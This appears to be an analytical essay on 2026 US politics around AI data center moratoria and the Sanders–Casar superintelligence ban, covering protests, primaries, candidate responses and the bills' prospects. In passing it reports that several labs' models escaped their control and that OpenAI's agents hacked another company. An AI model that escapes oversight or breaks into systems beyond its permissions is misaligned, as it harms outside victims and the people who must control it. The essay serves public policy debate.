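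The marketing theory explains why an executive might exaggerate what AI can do, but it explains less well the views of Hinton and Bengio, who aren't selling it, or why a company would advertise that its product might kill its customers. Marx's description of chatbots as "autocomplete on steroids", borrowed from the writer Ted Chiang, was also out of date by July 2026, when AI was writing most of the leading labs' code. The sponsors also differ less than Marx suggests, because Ocasio-Cortez put her name to findings that quote Hinton on extinction.

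Marx rejects the existential argument but wants the moratorium, while the LessWrong author accepts the argument but thinks the moratorium is risky. This makes some sense, since a construction freeze is exactly what someone who objects to the construction needs.

Sanders may also be losing some longtime allies. Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter on technology and labor, told Understanding AI that Sanders's comments about existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". He said many in the labor movement see AI as the latest version of automation and surveillance, which managers already use to cut jobs and watch workers. To workers bargaining over a contract, talk of an all-powerful machine can sound like their employer's claim that they are replaceable.

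Safety advocates can reply that the two fears have a common source. An AI that could do every job would put people out of work before it threatened anyone's life. Krueger raised this on the panel when he said nobody has a plan for how people would live. Unions have also been willing to work with safety advocates before. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, endorsed SB 1047, the bill Hanna complained about.

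### Does a freeze give the public control?

Jacobin, a socialist magazine, published arguments for and against data center moratoria in general. The essay against them, *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, calls a moratorium "a terrible idea" and a strategic blunder for the left. It argues that a moratorium would slow AI by depriving it of electricity, using the familiar tactics of people who don't want something built near them, but wouldn't give anyone a say over what companies do with AI. It also warns that moratoria would probably concentrate wealth further.

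That last claim sounds backward until one thinks about who already owns data centers. If nobody can build more, the existing ones become scarcer and more valuable, and a few large companies decide who may use them and at what price. A city or university that wanted to run its own AI would have to rent from them. (Two employees of Palantir, a data company with large government contracts, made a similar argument in the Washington Post, which Bender and Hanna ridiculed. Being convenient for Palantir doesn't make it wrong.)

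Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) replies that a moratorium was never the goal. It argues that stopping construction is the only leverage people have, because companies have no reason to accept public control while they can build what they like. This argument is also the best defense of the Sanders bill. Safety advocates would add that deliberation takes time, and that a public that has lost control of AI can't govern it, democratically or otherwise.

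But leverage is useful only for what people can gain with it, and the bill's conditions would not give the public a direct say over what the labs train.

### The London march

The other side has complaints too. On February 28, three weeks before the San Francisco march, about 300 people walked past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI organized the protest with Pull the Plug, a newer group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. According to PauseAI (2026), the official demand was for chief executives to publicly back a pause in developing advanced AI.

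Phil Hazelden, a programmer who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, went to his first protest that day and came home unhappy. He told readers of LessWrong that most of the speeches were "frankly dumb" and the mood was generic left-wing hostility to big technology companies. One speaker objected to monopolies and another to nuclear power. He hated a chant about sending chief executives and "techbros" back to the basement. Apart from extinction, he expects AI to be good for people, so his attendance supported a lot of things he didn't believe.

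Hazelden thought groups should be able to work together where they agree, but he didn't feel the other side was cooperating with him. At the assembly afterward, extinction came first in a long list of worries, and people at one table reported that they all agreed on a right to hide the AI button in WhatsApp.

Another marcher, sayyesdono, made the opposite complaint in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*. They heard too much "doomer" talk and too much praise for AI as a transformative technology, and called this the worst possible basis for a popular front. If each camp thought the other had taken over, the organizers may have struck a fair balance, but members of such a coalition seem unlikely to keep coming.

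They had reasons to try. PauseAI's previous London protest had drawn a few dozen people, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI, told the crowd that people with very different concerns had all come to "slow down". The marchers did agree on that, but Hazelden wanted to slow the training of smarter models, and many of the people around him were talking about data centers and water.

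Water is a particular source of tension. Almost two thirds of the people who spoke against the data center in Howell Township, Michigan, mentioned it, and a Heatmap analysis cited by Understanding AI found that it is the most common reason for local opposition in American press reports. Many AI safety advocates think the worry is greatly exaggerated, and they are right about the national figures. But a large data center can strain a dry town's water supply, so some local complaints are sound. Safety advocates also need the public to trust them about a danger nobody has seen yet, and that trust is hard to earn while campaigning on a claim they believe is false.

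### Rival candidates

In the 2026 Democratic primaries, the two camps sometimes spent money against each other. The clearest case was North Carolina's fourth district, where Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, a county commissioner, against Representative Valerie Foushee. Andrabi wrote that Jobs and Democracy PAC, a political fund financed by Anthropic, spent over $1.6 million to help Foushee in the last week of the race. The fund is tied to Public First Action, which Brad Carson co-founded, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). None of the ads for Foushee mentioned AI. Foushee won narrowly in March.

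Allam supported a federal ban on new AI data centers, and Foushee opposed one. So three weeks before Sanders announced his bill, money from the AI safety side had helped defeat a candidate who would probably have voted for it. Maréchal had warned progressives that an enemy's enemy isn't always a friend, and this seems a fair example. Carson's side could argue that Foushee, who sat on the House Democrats' AI commission, was well placed to write the kind of rules they wanted, but that argument is harder to accept because an AI company paid for the ads.

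In a similar contest in San Francisco, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, ran for Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress against Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff. Mission Local (2026) reported that Chakrabarti spent at least $8.8 million and came third in June with 18 percent of the vote. Wiener won the seat in November.

In New York, the camps were harder to tell apart. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent nearly $470,000 on Alex Bores by April. Bores lost his primary in June. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the winner, Micah Lasher, had cosponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, and also supports a data center moratorium. Voters could therefore support both causes by voting for him, even if donors had to choose between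 them.

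## Sanders's call to halt AI development, and the moratorium's other backers

In August 2026, Sanders called for a pause on AI development itself. This gave anyone who had backed the data center moratorium as a way to pause AI a more direct proposal to support, which made it easier to tell who those backers were. Most of the moratorium's political backers did not support the new proposal.

### The August letter

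In a letter of August 10 to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, Sanders (2026) wrote, "Pause AI development. Stop building machines that humans cannot control." OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported that models had escaped their control. Researchers had also just used AI to create new viruses, which Sanders feared could lead to bioweapons that kill tens of millions of people. The letter doesn't mention jobs, electricity, water or data centers.

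Sanders wanted the companies to keep promises they had already made. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, if its safety procedures couldn't keep pace. In 2025, Meta and OpenAI each said they would stop development if a model became dangerous enough and they lacked adequate safeguards. None of these promises depends on what other companies do, unlike the one the San Francisco marchers wanted.

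Sanders's case was strongest against OpenAI. According to *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company had slowed the release of its next model, Astra, the week before because its tests couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI had promised to halt at that level. The case against Anthropic was weaker, since the march organizers had complained that it dropped its promise in February.

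Sanders also cited the lab employees who had asked Washington to help build a way to slow down. Stanciuc points out that their reasoning conflicts with Sanders's, because they argued that no lab could realistically slow down on its own. Writing to three companies at once helps a little, but Sanders left out Google, xAI and every Chinese lab.

The letter warned that Sanders and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies didn't, but no bill accompanied it. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) described such a law as unlikely to pass in that Congress and predicted "messaging bills" and public pressure instead. Axios reported that on September 3 OpenAI released Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. Sanders announced a bill the same day.

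### A bill aimed at AI itself

Sanders's partner on the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The March bill would not stop the development of either superintelligence or advanced AI.

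The new bill also fills several gaps in the old one. The moratorium has no penalties, whereas Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and Hashim had criticized the March bill for not explaining how to reach one. The pause would also end once the regulator was ready, without waiting for Congress to pass laws on utility bills and union jobs. (That could make it very short. A president who disliked the pause could appoint a friendly secretary, publish lax rules and declare it over.)

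Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence too broadly, though. It includes any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Astra and its competitors arguably do this already. Read literally, the bill would ban models people use every day and leave the new department with few advanced systems to approve. The sponsors presumably didn't mean that, since Sanders described superintelligence in his September essay as a mind "smarter than any human". But a court would have to work from the bill's definition, and a permanent ban with prison terms needs a better one.

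Sanders didn't give up on the moratorium. The two bills would work better together, because a halt to training would leave less of an overhang if companies couldn't keep building data centers. But Sanders doesn't make this argument in the letter, the September essay or the press release for the new bill, none of which mentions data centers.

He also discussed data centers without mentioning extinction. In *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*, a New Yorker Radio Hour interview that came out four days after the letter, he said people across the political spectrum oppose data centers because they worry about their children's jobs and their own privacy, and wonder why they should help corporations owned by the richest people in the world.

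By the fall, Sanders had in effect begun to move parts of the March bill into separate bills. In June, Fortune reported, he had introduced a bill to create a public wealth fund, funded by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. That bill largely overlaps with the moratorium's condition on sharing the industry's wealth, and the September bill covers federal review. This leaves the moratorium as leverage mainly for job protection and the five rules about data centers.

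### Safety advocates and the new bill

In the spring, AI safety advocates had been warmer about Sanders than about his moratorium. In September, some people at AI labs endorsed the bill itself, Fortune reported. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety systems at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or terribly, and objected to "playing such games" with it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

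A LessWrong post, *A superintelligence bill was just introduced now is the time*, urged the rest of the field to join them. It asked research groups such as METR, MIRI and the Center for AI Safety to support the principle publicly even if they disliked the details, and to send their complaints to Sanders's office rather than post them in comments no politician would read. The post granted that the bill had many flaws, but argued that if advocates only nitpicked, neither Sanders nor anyone else would have much political reason to push for such a bill again.

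In March, another LessWrong author had cited the risk of polarization as a reason to be wary of the data center bill. The September author similarly feared that people would remember superintelligence as "that thing insane Bernie was talking about", but concluded that experts should defend the bill before this impression set in.

Both views could be right. Advocates had little to gain in March from endorsing a construction freeze that might delay AI by a few months. The September bill asks for what many of them want, so they have more to lose if it isn't taken seriously. It's less clear that their support would help, because the sponsors are two of the most prominent progressives in Congress, and endorsements from scientists wouldn't change that. One author proposed approaching Republicans directly. Sanders had begun to do so a week before the bill was unveiled, when he attended an AI conference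 alongside Steve Bannon and other Republicans.

One commenter on the post also liked the bill but corrected the claim that it was the first major AI legislation in the US, since the AI Kill Switch Act had come in July.

### What the 2028 candidates answered

Potential presidential candidates were much more cautious. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* asked nearly 20 Democrats whether they supported Sanders's call to the companies, whether they backed a data center moratorium, and whether they worried that regulation could make the US lose the AI race. Only one directly answered the first question, and none embraced a halt. About half, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg, didn't respond at all.

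The most telling response came from the office of Ocasio-Cortez, who had announced the moratorium with Sanders. Her chief of staff, Mike Casca, said she was "leading the data center moratorium bill in the House" but declined to comment on halting the technology, which suggests she may not have thought of her bill as a pause on AI.

Ocasio-Cortez's silence wasn't a refusal. In December 2025, her office had also declined to say whether she supported Sanders's original call for a moratorium, according to Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025), but three months later she joined him in announcing one. Her own campaign against data centers, however, has focused on other issues. Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026) describes how she confronted a federal environmental official with water from Morgan County, Georgia, where Meta had built a data center.

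Ro Khanna, who had argued against a moratorium at Stanford in February, told Axios he now supported a pause on construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, three states that tend to decide presidential elections. He said data centers there had "been shoved down the throats of communities". He didn't directly address a halt to AI, saying only that its development should follow the principles of Pope Leo's encyclical on the subject. A pause in three states would hardly slow AI, because developers could build in the other 47, so it makes sense only as a way to protect the people who live near the sites.

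Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticizing Sanders. "A pause is fine — but then what?" he asked. That is a good question about any pause on AI, but Emanuel said the time should go into a plan for America's energy needs. Unless Axios attached his answer to the wrong question, he did not address the demand to stop building uncontrollable machines.

Several others also changed the subject to data centers. Mark Kelly's spokesperson said communities that don't want data centers shouldn't have them, and aides to Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker pointed to a bill that would make data centers cover their own energy costs. By late September some hopefuls were proposing oversight of AI itself, but not a halt. Fortune reported that Newsom had ordered faster implementation of a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, and that Maryland Governor Wes Moore had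 announced a plan to regulate AI.

### "Hysterics"

Some on the left thought Democrats were already taking catastrophic risk far too seriously. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in The American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) blamed a "mass panic" on Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who had said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. They asked why anyone should panic when the government could use existing laws. Bender and Hanna had called the threat imaginary after Sanders's April panel, but Wimbish and Dayen focused more on the companies' motives.

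Wimbish and Dayen suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a slowdown because they were spending money so quickly. Amodei had proposed that the biggest AI companies coordinate to moderate their pace, which the article calls cartelization. He had also said the government and the public needed a stake in AI, which Wimbish and Dayen took as a request for taxpayers' money.

The suspicion is reasonable, but it counts more against a pause that the labs arrange among themselves than against the Sanders–Casar bill, which would impose one by law, with prison as a possible penalty for violators. If the companies do want an excuse to spend less, the data center moratorium would suit them better, because they could stop paying for new buildings and keep earning money from the old ones.

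Existing laws cover some of what frightened people. Sanders called the OpenAI model's break-in a clear violation of federal law. But a hacking law lets the government punish a company only after a break-in, so it offers little protection against extinction.

On December 1, Sanders answered the charge of alarmism in a Senate speech that called AI a national emergency. He granted that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). He said that if a restaurant made its customers sick, every state in the country would shut it down. That comparison isn't ideal, because the state acts only after people are ill. Casar made a better one in September, when he said cutting-edge AI was less regulated than the average food truck, which generally needs a permit before it sells anything.

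### Bills, water and votes

The politicians who took up the moratorium after March gave reasons much closer to Food & Water Watch's than to those in Sanders's letter. New York's one-year moratorium applies to hyperscale data centers, the huge ones that cloud and AI companies build. The New Yorker Radio Hour discusses it alongside public concern about electricity, water, jobs and privacy, and does not mention extinction. New York has a separate law for frontier AI, the RAISE Act, so its legislators didn't need a construction freeze to address that danger. Fourteen other states had considered restricting data centers by August.

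In Georgia, Senator Raphael Warnock called for a statewide moratorium after visiting the proposed site of an OpenAI data center. According to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), he would let a project go ahead if it didn't raise water or electricity bills, didn't pollute, and didn't involve nondisclosure agreements or sweetheart deals. These conditions would not restrict what AI models OpenAI could train there.

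Some Republican candidates also supported a pause before the midterms. Mike Rogers, the party's nominee for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium, and Stacy Garrity, its nominee for governor of Pennsylvania, wanted a "pause". Axios treats these positions as a response to angry voters, and cites a Fox News poll in which 70% opposed an AI data center in their own community.

On November 17, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, House members and members-elect stood outside the Capitol to demand a national moratorium. Food & Water Watch, which had started the national campaign a year earlier, hosted them. According to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026), Chellie Pingree of Maine said that data centers are raising costs, straining the grid, and dirtying air and water. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts accused the White House of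 being "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI", which could include almost any danger, but neither of them named loss of control or extinction.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, had called for a moratorium the week before, urging his party to act before it lost its Senate majority. Newsweek describes the call as a reaction to heavy Republican losses. Hawley's record on data centers is about electricity. In February he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would require data centers to have their own power source, so that families wouldn't pay for the centers' power.

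Hawley does worry about AI escaping control. After OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July, he opened an investigation into OpenAI, and at a Senate hearing he asked who is liable "when AI goes rogue". Newsweek counts the investigation as part of his record on AI and data centers, but the only complaint about data centers it quotes from him is about electricity costs. So even a senator who shares some of the safety advocates' fears may want a moratorium mainly because of electricity bills.

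Measures short of a moratorium could also satisfy many of its other backers. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, had a bill to make technology companies pay for the power and infrastructure their data centers need. The Senate blocked it, but President Trump said he would have signed it. AI safety advocates had reason to worry that companies would buy off the larger members of the coalition first, and a law like Husted's could have that effect.

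Sanders draws a more hopeful lesson from the same politics. In his December speech he called the midterm results "an unmistakable message" to Congress, since voters had passed 46 of 47 measures to restrict data center development. Those voters were deciding about buildings, so they didn't endorse a pause on AI. A Politico poll that Giella cites is better evidence for him. About two thirds of the Americans surveyed saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, though they gave up nothing by saying so.

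### The bill's prospects

Sanders introduced the Senate bill alone. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic cosponsors, including McGovern, Rashida Tlaib of Michigan and Dan Goldman of New York. Casar, who leads the superintelligence bill in the House, was not among them.

Both bills then stalled in committee. At the end of August, the U.S. Senate's record for S. 4214 still showed no action after its referral to the Commerce Committee on March 25, and the House version was also in committee. Supporters were still urging Congress to pass the legislation in November. Few people had expected it to advance. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data center construction* (2026) called it unlikely to advance in either chamber. In May, a small prediction market, Manifold's *Will the AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S.4214) pass Congress*, gave it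 an 8% chance of passing both chambers by January 3, 2027. That estimate was high even then, and with a month left the chance is close to zero. Both bills expire when this Congress ends, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

They will do so in a much friendlier Congress. McGovern is the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, which controls how most major bills reach the floor, so he will presumably chair it. Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, is the senior member on their side of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, and could hold hearings on AI and jobs if he becomes chair. The House Energy and Commerce Committee has the main jurisdiction over the moratorium. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists Frank Pallone of New Jersey as its ranking Democrat. The bill will need Pallone's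 help. He was not an original cosponsor, though that doesn't mean he opposes it.

After the election Sanders wrote on X that there were "no more excuses, Democrats must deliver". A moratorium could now pass the House, which was hardly imaginable in March, but it probably can't become law before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind. His administration has pushed for more data centers, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. The superintelligence bill faces the same obstacles and has fewer supporters.

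But Democrats don't need the president's signature to investigate. In August, Axios expected them to use subpoenas to hold technology executives to account if they won either chamber. Such investigations could help AI safety advocates more than a freeze that never passes. Committees could make the labs hand over what they know about models that have escaped their control, whereas the moratorium bill's subpoenas would cover only the freeze and the data center reports. However, the new committee chairs would decide what to investigate, and the investigation Ocasio-Cortez has called for is into data centers and water quality.
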